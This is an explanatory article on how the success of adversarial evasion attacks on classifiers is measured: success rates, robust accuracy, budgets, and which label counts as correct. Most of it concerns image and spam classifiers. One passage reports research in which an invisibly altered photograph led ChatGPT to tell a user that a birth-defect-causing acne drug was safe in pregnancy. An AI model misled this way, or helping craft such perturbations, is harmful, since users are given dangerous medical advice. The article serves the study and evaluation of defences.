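# When a fooled classifier counts as a successful attack

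## Classifiers, attacks and the basic success count

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, a malware scanner sorts files into malicious and harmless ones, and an image classifier picks a label such as "stop sign" from a list that may have a thousand entries. Engineers now build most classifiers with machine learning. They run a model on many examples with known answers, adjust it until its outputs mostly match those answers, and then use it on inputs without known answers.

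Some people benefit when a classifier is wrong, and they can alter the inputs they send it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists early cases from 2004, when two research groups defeated simple spam filters. In 2013, two other groups independently found an effective method against neural networks. They computed which change to the input would most increase the model's error, then altered the input in that direction.

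Researchers measure how well such an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack is judged to have worked. An attack usually counts as having worked if the classifier gave the wrong answer, regardless of how the input was changed. By this rule, a spammer who gets an advertisement past the filter by garbling it has succeeded, even if nobody can read the advertisement. Whether such a case should count as a success depends on the attacker's goal, which can't be determined from the success rate alone.

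### Attacker, defender and threat model

The attacks at issue happen when a trained model is in use, and the attacker changes only the input. Security researchers call these evasion attacks, to distinguish them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and from attempts to copy the model or extract private data from it. The defender is whoever builds or runs the classifier and bears the consequences of its mistakes.

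Goodfellow's lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) treats the attacker and defender as players in a game. The defender normally outputs a label and tries to minimize some kind of error rate. The attacker chooses inputs that the rules permit, and need not be trying to maximize that same error rate. Someone trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building, for example, needs the system to mistake him for a person with access, not just for another stranger. An attack is targeted if it needs one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The distinction disappears for a filter that either blocks a post or lets it through, because each post has only one possible wrong answer.

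If the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks and, in Goodfellow's account, usually wins. Defence becomes extremely difficult when the defender commits first and the attacker adapts.

A threat model is a statement of such assumptions, covering what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. A success rate means little unless the reader knows this information and which classifier was attacked. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested an attack that prepares its inputs on a stand-in model and then sends them to the real target. Its success rate was 87.39 per cent against an ordinary image classifier and 2.17 per cent against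 one with a defence from 2020.

### What the attacker changes, and what the right answer is

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an input. For an image, the altered version is x′ = x + δ, where x is the original's pixel values and δ is the perturbation. For a text, the perturbation might be a few swapped or misspelt words. The budget is the limit that a test sets on the size or kind of perturbation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses a budget of 4/255 in one of its main tests, so no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Djilani and colleagues list earlier work that allowed 16/255.

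A larger budget lets an attack change the input more, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its budget. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the success rate at 90 per cent and measured the smallest distortion that reached it.

Every test also needs a correct answer to compare against, and an attack can change what that answer is. The original label is the correct answer for the input before the attack. The true label is the correct answer for the input as it now stands. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 until it is plainly a 7, the original label is 3 and the true label is 7, and a classifier that answers "7" is wrong by the first and right by the second. (A tester can also compare the new answer with the classifier's own earlier one, which makes three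 possible comparisons in all.)

Tests usually give an altered photograph its original label because finding the true label takes a person, and Goodfellow notes that checking every attacked image this way is slow and expensive. Testers therefore choose a budget that ought to keep the class the same. Goodfellow says the budget should be as large as it can be without changing the class, and he calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep the change invisible.

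Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the belief behind this practice the proximity assumption, and claim only that it holds approximately, for small perturbations. Experiments on artificial data can avoid the assumption. In the toy experiments of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), sums over groups of an input's features determine its class, so a program can recompute the true label after every change and reject any attack that altered it. The paper's experiments on realistic data use the original label instead.

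Content is what the input must still show, say or do for the attacker to benefit, such as the insult in an abusive post or the harmful function in a piece of malware. Content and the true label are often preserved or lost together, but one can change without the other. Suppose a rewrite turns a threat against a named person into a vague insult aimed at nobody. The post is still abusive, so its true label is unchanged, but it no longer serves an attacker who wanted to frighten that person. A content-destroying attack changes the classifier's answer by removing or spoiling the content.

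The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded and whether the content survived. When the only question is whether a classifier's label is wrong, one line of code can be the judge, because it only has to compare two labels. Harder questions need more than a comparison of labels. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine judges in tests of chatbots, where the judge may be a human reader, a program that searches for a fixed string, or another language model. They distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, and warn that a criterion can be perfectly precise and still worthless, such as a rule that counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus".

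### The changing sense of "adversarial example"

The meaning of "adversarial example", the usual name for an attacked input, has changed over the years. The 2013 paper that introduced the term used it for an ordinary image with a change too small for a person to notice that made the classifier go wrong. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write that paper, later came to prefer a much wider definition, which covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Under this definition, the change need not be small, and the attacker need not start from an existing input. One of his examples is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material".

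Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also adopt the wide definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They observe that the literature has no consistent definition, and that recent papers had frequently used "adversarial example" for a restricted, often small, perturbation of a correctly classified input.

The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues gives a third definition of an adversarial example, a modified input that "induces" misclassification. If only inputs that succeed count as adversarial examples, the error rate on them is 100 per cent by definition, as Goodfellow points out. To measure how often attacks succeed, the denominator must also include the failed attempts.

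The wide sense also fits some of what attackers do in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the pictures instead of using the optimisation methods of the research literature. These techniques all remove something from an image, and enough cropping, masking or blurring would remove the likeness that the fraud depends on.

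### Counting successes

Suppose a company runs a filter over 1,000 abusive posts, and the filter catches 900 of them. An attacker then rewrites each of those 900 posts, and 540 of the new versions pass the filter.

The usual formula is:

**attack success rate = inputs right before the attack and wrong after it ÷ inputs right before the attack**

Here that gives 540 ÷ 900, or 60 per cent. In the notation of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, f is the classifier and c is the correct answer. The formula calculates the share of inputs with f(x) = c(x) for which f(x′) ≠ c(x), so it compares the classifier's new answer with the original label. The 60 per cent is a raw success rate because it counts any wrong answer, regardless of what happened to the post.

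Papers use different names for the success rate. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports a "fooling rate" of 69.1 per cent for a simulated attack that places four metal reflectors on and around a vehicle to mislead a radar image classifier.

The fraction excludes the 100 posts that the filter missed at the outset, because they would have passed without any attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio-track attacks on models that answer questions about video, gives the standard reason for excluding such inputs, which is that they would inflate the rate with errors the model makes anyway. Including the 100 posts here would raise the rate to 64 per cent (640 of 1,000).

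Robust accuracy measures the defender's success as the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. In the example, the classifier still catches 360 of the 1,000 posts, so robust accuracy is 36 per cent, provided that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

| Posts | Number | In the attack success rate | In robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
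| Missed before the attack | 100 | not in the count | error |
| Caught before, passed after | 540 | success | error |
| Caught before and after | 360 | failure | correct |

The 100 early misses count as errors here because robust accuracy measures the classifier's performance. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines an input as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly to begin with and keeps that label under every perturbation in the budget. An attacker whose post already gets past the classifier can leave it unchanged, which every budget allows.

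The two measures fit together through clean accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with no attack at all. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the relation:

**accuracy after the attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)**

The classifier labels 90 per cent of the posts correctly before the attack, and 40 per cent of those labels remain correct after it, so accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or 36 per cent. If the attack is the strongest one tried, this is the measured robust accuracy. The success rate therefore equals one minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100 per cent. In the example, one minus robust accuracy is 64 per cent, the inflated figure from before.

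Djilani and colleagues chose the success rate for comparing attacks because robust accuracy mixes a model's robustness with its clean accuracy. A second invented filter catches only 600 of the 1,000 posts and loses 60 per cent of those to the attack. Its robust accuracy is 24 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the first filter, though the attack has the same success rate against both. But the success rate alone can make a useless filter look robust. If a filter catches ten posts in a thousand and loses one of them to the attack, the success rate is only 10 per cent. Anyone choosing a filter needs clean accuracy alongside the success rate.

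Unlike the usual formula, theirs covers all inputs and counts every change of prediction. The two give the same result if the model classifies every input correctly before the attack. But if a filter makes mistakes, a rewrite that caused it to catch a post it had previously missed would count as a success under their formula, even though this is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

The names for the accuracy figures are also unsettled. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for a software library that tests models under attack, reserves "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on the samples the model classified correctly before the attack. By that definition, adversarial accuracy in the example would be 40 per cent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for a share of all inputs, which here is 36 per cent, so readers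 need to check which denominator a source uses.

Measured robust accuracy can also overstate how robust a classifier is. Strictly, an input is safe only if no perturbation within the budget fools the classifier, but checking every perturbation is generally computationally infeasible. Testers instead run a set of attacks and count an input as safe if they all fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that the result is an upper bound, because a stronger, undiscovered attack could lower it. The paper uses AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks run together, which RobustBench also uses for its scores. In the invented example, if a second attacker got 60 of the remaining 360 posts through, robust accuracy would drop from 36 to 30 per cent with no change to the filter.

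None of these figures depends on what the 540 posts now contain. One rewrite may have kept every insult and changed a few letters. Another may have passed because the insult is gone, in which case the filter was right to let it through. The valid success rate is the share of the 900 that pass and still contain what the attacker needs. Calculating it requires reading the 540 posts and counting those that are still abusive.

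## Deciding when the defence has failed

Tests of defended classifiers rarely include that reading. The tester sets a budget, runs an attack within it, and records a failure whenever the classifier's answer differs from the original label. Gilmer and colleagues inferred roughly these rules from well over fifty papers on defences, many of which did not state their rules clearly.

The rule is an odd way to measure what the attacker gained. It makes more sense for a defender who has to decide whether a defence works.

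### Why every wrong answer counts

A defender seldom knows what a future attacker will want. One may need a stop sign to pass for one particular other sign, while another is satisfied with any confusion. A classifier that gives no wrong answers within the budget is safe from both, because each of them needs a wrong answer of some kind. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, point out that an attack that can use any wrong answer is in theory strictly easier than one that needs a particular answer. A defence that withstands the easier attack therefore withstands the harder one too. (In practice, a search aimed at each wrong class in turn sometimes does better than one general search, so they recommend running both.)

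This reasoning works in only one direction. Attackers can't benefit from errors if the classifier makes none, but an error it does make may not benefit any attacker. Gilmer and colleagues assume that, for the attacker, causing a labelling error is the same as succeeding. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, the defender may care about only one error, a malicious program that passes as harmless. The defender's rule is a cautious way to judge a defence, but that caution can lead to overstating what attackers gain.

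Some tests are run without a particular attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues note that a tester may instead want to learn how a system behaves in the worst conditions it might encounter, or to measure how far machines still fall short of people. Random testing is poor at finding the worst conditions. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack searches for it deliberately. Because the tester doesn't need to check whether an error would benefit an attacker, there is no reason to excuse any error.

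A strict count also suits robustness claims, because such a claim covers every perturbation in the budget, and a single counterexample refutes it for that input. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. They also insist on a stated threat model, since without one a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The counterexample must stay within that threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim.

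Defenders have often overestimated how robust their defences are. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together found 18 proposed defences to be less robust than their papers had reported. A rule that let defenders dismiss some wrong answers as harmless would have made it easier to overestimate robustness.

The last reason is practical, since a program can apply the rule at every step of a long search. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack with full knowledge of an image classifier generally needs up to 100 or 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255, and an attack without that knowledge may need more than 100,000 queries. No person could inspect an image at each of those steps. Comparing labels also requires no judgement, so two laboratories that run the same test can expect the same count.

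### Worst-case error

The rule has a standard mathematical form. With f for the classifier and c for the correct answer, as before, it is:

**worst-case error = average over inputs x of [ max over x′ within the budget of 1{f(x′) ≠ c(x)} ]**

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For each input x, the maximum is 1 if the classifier gives at least one permitted version x′ a label other than the original, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the share of inputs on which the defence fails.

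Worst-case error is therefore one minus robust accuracy, and for the 1,000 abusive posts the measured figure is 64 per cent.

Worst-case error takes the worst case for each input separately, then averages across inputs. Gilmer and colleagues stress that this average guarantees nothing in the worst case. A filter with a worst-case error of 5 per cent may still fail on the most important post.

When a tester runs several attacks, the reported error rate depends on whether the results are averaged before or after the worst is chosen. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for such tests, describes a common shortcut of computing an error rate for each attack and reporting the highest. He recommends taking the worst result for each input first and averaging afterwards. If each of 100 attacks fools the classifier on just one of 100 inputs, and that input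 is different for each attack, the shortcut gives an error rate of 1 per cent and his method gives 100 per cent. This is an extreme case, and Carlini and colleagues, who make the same recommendation, say that the two figures are often very close in practice. Even the higher figure is only a lower bound on the true worst-case error, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

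The worst case also ignores how rare the errors are. An input with one bad version among billions counts the same as an input that almost any noise would spoil. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object to this for systems that face random disturbance and no attacker. They imagine a network for diagnosing diseases that withstands every perturbation on 80 per cent of the test scans but is often misled by ordinary noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that withstands 95 per cent of random perturbations overall, even if it is fully robust on far fewer scans. They propose averaging the error over a chosen distribution of perturbations. This measure is better suited to faulty scanners than to spam, because spammers search for the one version that works.

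### Defences that may reject an input

Some classifiers can reject an input instead of labelling it. A content filter might hold a doubtful post for a human moderator, and an image classifier might return "abstain". The formula above counts this as an error because "abstain" is not the original label. If rejection is a safe response, the tester can change the rule so that an attack succeeds only if the classifier accepts the input and labels it incorrectly.

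*Generative Adversarial Training for Adversarial Example Detection and Robust Classification* (*GAT*, 2019) uses this rule and notes that error and accuracy then no longer add up to 100 per cent. Of the 900 posts that the filter originally caught, it still blocks 360 after the attack. Suppose that it now holds another 240 for a moderator and lets the other 300 through. Accuracy on the attacked posts is then 40 per cent, error is 33 per cent, and the other 27 per cent are rejections. The attack success rate is 60 per cent if a rejection counts as an error and 33 per cent if it does not.

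If rejections are never penalised, no attack can beat a classifier that rejects everything. The usual safeguard is to count rejections of unaltered inputs as errors. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) does this in a proposed contest for classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. A classifier may abstain on any attacked image, but to enter it must correctly label at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary images. After that, one confident error on a valid attack image breaks the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how accuracy on ordinary inputs falls as the rejection threshold becomes stricter. They add that in some settings a classifier may reject attacked inputs but must still label ordinary noisy ones correctly.

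Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) show in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this safeguard leaves a large gap. They tested CCAT, a 2020 defence that rejects inputs on which the classifier's confidence is low, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.4. CCAT rejected only 1.82 per cent of the unaltered digits, and its robust accuracy was 75.50 per cent when rejecting altered digits was not penalised. But for 99.30 per cent of the digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 could trigger a rejection. If those rejections counted as errors, robust accuracy could be no higher than 0.7 per cent.

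Whether a rejection should count as a successful attack depends on what happens next. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, so that a person may have to step in and adjust the speed. That could be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt traffic. Content moderators can more easily handle a few hundred extra posts, though not an unlimited number.

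Their solution is to make the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the change. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as much as a wrong answer, and the penalty stays the same or falls as the perturbation grows. In one version it falls linearly, so a rejection counts half as much as an error at half the budget and nothing at the full budget. They also recommend reporting a curve of the failure rate against α, a fraction of the budget. Errors always count as failures, but rejections count only for changes up to that fraction. At α = 1 this gives the ordinary worst-case error, and at α = 0 rejecting an altered input carries no penalty. Readers can then find the point on the curve that fits their own system.

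### Three answers to compare with

All these formulas use the original label as the right answer. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three tests of success in the literature. The tests differ in what they compare with the classifier's new answer, f(x′).

| New answer compared with | Attack succeeds if | Name in Diochnos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
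| The classifier's old answer | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | prediction change |
| The original label | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | corrupted instance |
| The true label | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | error region |

Comparing the new answer with the old one is the easiest test to run because it needs no correct labels. It measures whether the classifier's answer stays the same, not whether it is right. As Wang and colleagues note, a useless network that always gives the same wrong answer passes this test perfectly.

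The original label suits cases where the attack has damaged the input and the classifier should recover what was there before, hence the name "corrupted instance". Of the three labels, only the true label can be used to check whether the classifier is wrong about the altered input, and Diochnos and colleagues argue that the default definition should use it.

With only two classes, there are eight possible cases:

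| Right before the attack? | Did the attack change the truth? | Did the answer change? | Success against old answer | Success against original label | Success against true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
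| no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The three comparisons are certain to agree only when the classifier labelled the original input correctly and the attack did not change the true label. f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then the same label, so the tester can use any of them. If they are not all the same and there are only two classes, the new output must match at least one of them and differ from at least one other, so the comparisons disagree. With more classes, they may still agree. For example, if an attacker redraws a correctly classified 3 as a 7 and the classifier outputs "1", the attack counts as a success under all three.

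If the classifier was right before the attack, its old answer matches the original label, and if the attack didn't change the truth, that label is still correct for the altered input. The usual attack success rate ensures the first condition by excluding every input the classifier got wrong before the attack. It doesn't ensure that the truth stays unchanged. That depends entirely on the budget, so the defender's rule is sound for small budgets and becomes less reliable as they grow.

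How small the noise must be depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues say people can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. That is 51 steps on the 255-step scale, compared with 4 in the RobustBench test mentioned earlier.

When a rewrite changes a post's correct label, the usual formula can make two kinds of error. It counts as successful a rewrite that passes only because the insult is gone, and it can also miss a real mistake by the filter. Suppose an attacker adds a threat to a harmless post and the filter still lets it through. The filter's answer matches the original label, "harmless", so the formula records a failed attack.

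### Two examples with bits

Diochnos and colleagues study these differences with inputs made of bits, because a program can then compute the correct answer exactly from a formula. In their test problems, the correct answer is 1 if every bit on a certain list is 1, and 0 otherwise. The smallest useful case has two bits, x1 and x2, and the formula "x1 and x2", so the correct answer is 1 for the input (1,1) and 0 for the other three inputs.

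A perfect classifier for the function "x1 and x2" always outputs the correct label. If an attacker changes the input from (1,1) to (0,1), the classifier's output changes from 1 to 0. The new output differs from both the old output and the original label, so the attack succeeds by either comparison. But 0 is the correct label for (0,1), so the attack fails when the output is compared with the true label of the changed input. Every attack on a perfect classifier fails by this last comparison, because the classifier's output is correct for every input.

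Suppose a classifier reads x1 but ignores x2, and an attacker changes (1,1) to (1,0). The classifier answers 1 both times, which matches its old answer and the original label, so neither comparison shows an error. But the correct answer for (1,0) is 0, and only a comparison with the true label of the changed input shows that the classifier is wrong.

The differences remain if the attacker may start from any of the four inputs and change at most one bit. The worst-case error, computed over all four, is:

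| Classifier | Against old answer | Against original label | Against true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes "x1 and x2" (perfect) | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Reads only x1 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

A single change can alter the perfect classifier's answer on every input except (0,0). The classifier that reads only x1 is wrong only on (1,0), but every input except (0,1) is either (1,0) or one change away from it. The two comparisons that ignore the true label still rank the classifiers correctly here, but they make the perfect one look badly broken.

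Counting an attack as successful whenever it changes the classifier's answer can also make a weak classifier look strong. Suppose the inputs are long strings of random bits, the classifier answers 1 only if 100 particular bits are all 1, and the correct answer depends on just four bits. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker has to change 50 bits on average to alter the classifier's answer, but at most five on average to make it wrong. The attacker sets the four bits that matter to 1, which makes the correct answer 1, while the classifier almost always still answers 0 because some of the other bits it checks are 0.

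Diochnos and colleagues prove that every imperfect classifier of random bits can still be attacked under the stricter comparison. If the inputs have 10,000 bits and the classifier starts with an error rate of 1 per cent, changing about 117 bits is enough to raise the error rate to 50 per cent. The proof covers only uniformly random bits, and they say that images and speech are different.

### When nobody knows the true label

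In the bit examples, a formula gives the correct answer for every altered input. No such formula exists for photographs or posts, and anyone who had one could use it instead of the classifier being tested. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the comparison with the true label as "typically not measurable" and use the original label instead.

A search makes the shortage of true labels worse, because finding the worst case by the true label would require the correct answer for every candidate the attack considers. Asking people to label only the attack's final outputs requires fewer labels, but it can miss errors. The search may have returned a version whose true label had changed and passed over another that the classifier really got wrong.

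Brown and colleagues had to use human judges because their contest sets no limit on how far an attacker may change an image. An attack image can be any picture and need not have an original label. The task is to tell birds from bicycles, which people find very easy. An image breaks the defence only if the classifier confidently assigns it to one class and all the judges agree that it plainly shows the other. Each team may submit at most ten attacks a day because people have to check them, and defenders can appeal if they disagree with the judges.

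Some altered inputs have no true label. If an attack turns a photograph of a bird into static, the classifier's answer is neither right nor wrong. Under the defender's rule, the attack counts as a success whenever the classifier stops answering "bird". Brown and colleagues treat an ambiguous image as invalid, so it can't break a defence.

Contest judges only have to decide whether a defence is broken, but anyone reporting a success rate also has to choose a denominator. Suppose an attack alters 100 images and gets a wrong label on 60 of them, but 20 of those 60 are now static. The raw success rate is 60 per cent. If the static images count as failed attacks, the rate is 40 per cent. If the tester drops them, it is 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent.

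If ruined images are dropped from the count, an attack that reduced 95 images to static and got wrong labels on the other five would score 100 per cent. They should stay in the denominator as failures, because the attacker tried to fool the classifier and static shows nothing it could mislabel. The report should also give their number, since an attacker who wanted to ruin the images would count them as successes. A classifier that can abstain can reasonably do so on static, and a tester interested in that ability can score those images separately.

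### Using a reference classifier

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, put a second classifier in the place of the truth. They call it the base or reference classifier, and for images their example is human vision. With g for the reference, a perturbation δ of an input x counts as adversarial if all of these conditions hold:

- δ is within the budget;
- f(x) = g(x), so the classifier agreed with the reference before the attack;
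- g(x + δ) = g(x), so the reference gives the altered input the same label as before;
- f(x + δ) ≠ g(x), so the classifier no longer agrees.

If the reference is always right, only one of the eight cases in the earlier table meets these conditions, the one that is a success under all three comparisons. A 3 redrawn to look like a 7 doesn't qualify, because the reference's label changes too. An image of static doesn't qualify either if the reference can output "none of these". The formal definition gives g only two possible outputs, so a tester would have to add that option.

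This strictness leaves some wrong answers uncounted, as the classifier that reads only x1 shows. Its worst-case error by the true label was 75 per cent. With the truth as the reference, it is 25 per cent, because only the change from (0,0) to (1,0) qualifies as an attack. The measure excludes the input (1,0) because the classifier was already wrong about it, which Suggala and colleagues consider an ordinary error. It also excludes the change from (1,1) to (1,0), because that change alters the correct answer, even though the classifier then gets the input wrong. A low score on this measure therefore does not mean that every altered input gets the right label.

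Suggala and colleagues developed the definition to settle a dispute over whether a classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Earlier papers had argued that none could, although people seem to manage both when they look at pictures. The conflict can come from the usual formula. If two inputs lie close together but have different correct labels, an accurate classifier must change its answer between them, and the formula penalises that change. Suggala and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears under their definition if the reference is itself the most accurate classifier possible. They also prove that the usual formula does no harm under what they call the margin condition, which is that no permitted change can alter the best available label.

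A small experiment illustrates the condition. It used 100,000 points spread over two squares on either side of a dividing line, with no point closer to the line than 1. In one square, 70 per cent of the points had the label 1, and in the other 30 per cent did, so no classifier could have an error rate below 30 per cent. Simple classifiers were then trained to resist attacks, with each point's original label treated as the right answer. For budgets up to 1, the classifiers reached the best possible error rate of 30 per cent. Above 1, an attacker could push points across the line, and with enough weight on robustness the error on unaltered points rose above 30 per cent. Training made the classifiers worse because the rule that a point keeps its original label no longer matched the truth.

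Whether real data meet the margin condition is less clear. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies which suggest that CIFAR-10 photographs do not meet it for changes above 0.1 per pixel. They leave the question open for the smaller changes that tests typically allow.

People are too slow to serve as the reference during a search, so Suggala and colleagues suggest that a large model trained on related data might replace them. But if the same perturbation misleads both this model and the classifier under test, the reference label changes too, and a real attack is not counted.

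### The unlimited-budget check

Carlini and colleagues recommend one test with no limit on how much the attack can change the input. The attack should then succeed on every input, if only by replacing it with a real example of another class, such as turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. If the attack does not reach 100 per cent, they conclude that the tester is applying it incorrectly.

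A limit on the attacker can be so loose that it has almost no effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5, they can turn every image into the same solid grey. The classifier must give all of these images the same answer, so its accuracy can't exceed that of random guessing, which is 10 per cent for ten equally common classes. A paper that reports 40 per cent accuracy at this limit contains a mistake.

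This check is useful because attacks often fail for reasons other than a good defence. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as the input changes. Some defences distort the gradient, so the attack fails even though there are nearby inputs that the model gets wrong. Carlini and colleagues therefore also look for results that can't be right. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence is reported to do better against a stronger attacker, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

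The 100 per cent is not evidence that the classifier is vulnerable, because a perfect classifier would produce it too. A perfect classifier labels the new photograph of a dog "dog", but the defender's rule records a failure because the original label was "cat". By the true label, the same classifier makes no errors at any budget. Only a classifier whose output never changes could avoid failures under the defender's rule. A classifier that labels everything "cat" is worthless, but no attack on a photograph of a cat can succeed against it by the original label.

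Every working attack succeeds 100 per cent of the time when distortion is unlimited, so that success rate can't be used to compare classifiers. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to report how much distortion the attack needed, as the mean or median distance from the original input to the nearest misclassified one. Testers who prefer a success rate can state a distortion threshold and count any attack that exceeds it as a failure.

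On MNIST, nobody can credibly claim a median robustness above 9, calculated as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues measured the distance from each digit to the most similar image with a different label, and the median was less than 9. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could therefore replace the typical digit with a real example of a different digit.

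They consider a plot of the success rate against the budget more informative than any single figure. When the budget is small, the successes are mostly real errors by the classifier, but at large budgets they include images that have turned grey or become pictures of something else. The curve rises throughout and doesn't show where the attack stopped fooling the classifier and began changing the correct answer.

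## Stating what the attacker needs to keep

An altered input can stay within the budget and still be of no use to the attacker. To count only useful successes, a tester has to write down what content must survive, which depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose a compromising photograph gets past a filter only because the face is blurred beyond recognition. An attacker who wanted to humiliate the person in the photograph has failed, but one who wanted to get any forbidden picture onto the site has succeeded.

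### Five sets of rules

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit. Their five sets of rules differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what must be true of the result. They argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should offer at least one realistic example of it. They describe their own examples as sketches.

| Rules | Given starting point? | What must be true of the result | Example they accept |
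|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | yes | a person cannot detect any change | none found |
| Preserved content | yes | it still has the same content | illegally streaming a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | no | it looks like a real input to a person | a banned visitor in disguise |
| Required content or payload | no | it carries content of the required kind | spam, malware |
| No constraint | no | nothing | unlocking a stolen phone |

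In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view fight to people who haven't paid, and a program looks for streams that match the original broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, but the stream must still show that fight.

In the disguise example, a group of people banned from a building want to get any one member inside. Cameras compare faces with a list. Guards, who don't know the faces on the list, watch for odd behaviour and check that everyone's face is visible. Nobody compares a disguise with the face underneath, so any disguise will do if it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face.

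A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. A malware author can write any program that does the intended damage. The program only has to run, because no person needs to look at it. The phone thief has the most freedom, because anything held up to the camera counts as a successful attack if it unlocks the phone.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the attacker needs a change that nobody can detect, and found no compelling case. A subtle attack is often easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually try a cruder one or start from a different input.

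Two later papers disagree. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studies ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and calls attacks on them a perfect example of a threat that fits the small-change rules. An advertising network has to get particular advertisements through, so it can't keep drawing new ones until one gets past the blocker, and the user should not notice the attack. The example is good support for requiring a given starting point, but weaker support for requiring indistinguishable changes, because web users never see the unaltered advertisement to compare it with the altered one. The altered version only has to look like an ordinary advertisement for the same product.

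In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked chatbots that answer questions about pictures. They altered a photograph of an acne drug that can cause birth defects, and ChatGPT told the user that the drug was generally safe to take during pregnancy. They argue that the harm is possible because the changes are invisible, so the user gets no hint that the model is responding to a different image. Yet the drug photograph needed a budget of 32/255, and they concede that attentive users could notice some of their changes, though an attack that fools only some users may still achieve its purpose. To fool them, the photograph has to look ordinary, which is the non-suspicious rule.

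### One message or any message

A spammer may want to get one particular message past a filter, or may accept any message that sells the product. Gilmer and colleagues credit this distinction to earlier research on spam. It affects how a judge checks the content and how a tester counts successes.

The judge has to compare the altered message with the original only if the attacker needs that particular message. If any message of a certain kind will do, the altered version and a description of that kind are enough. The bird-or-bicycle contest of Brown and colleagues works this way.

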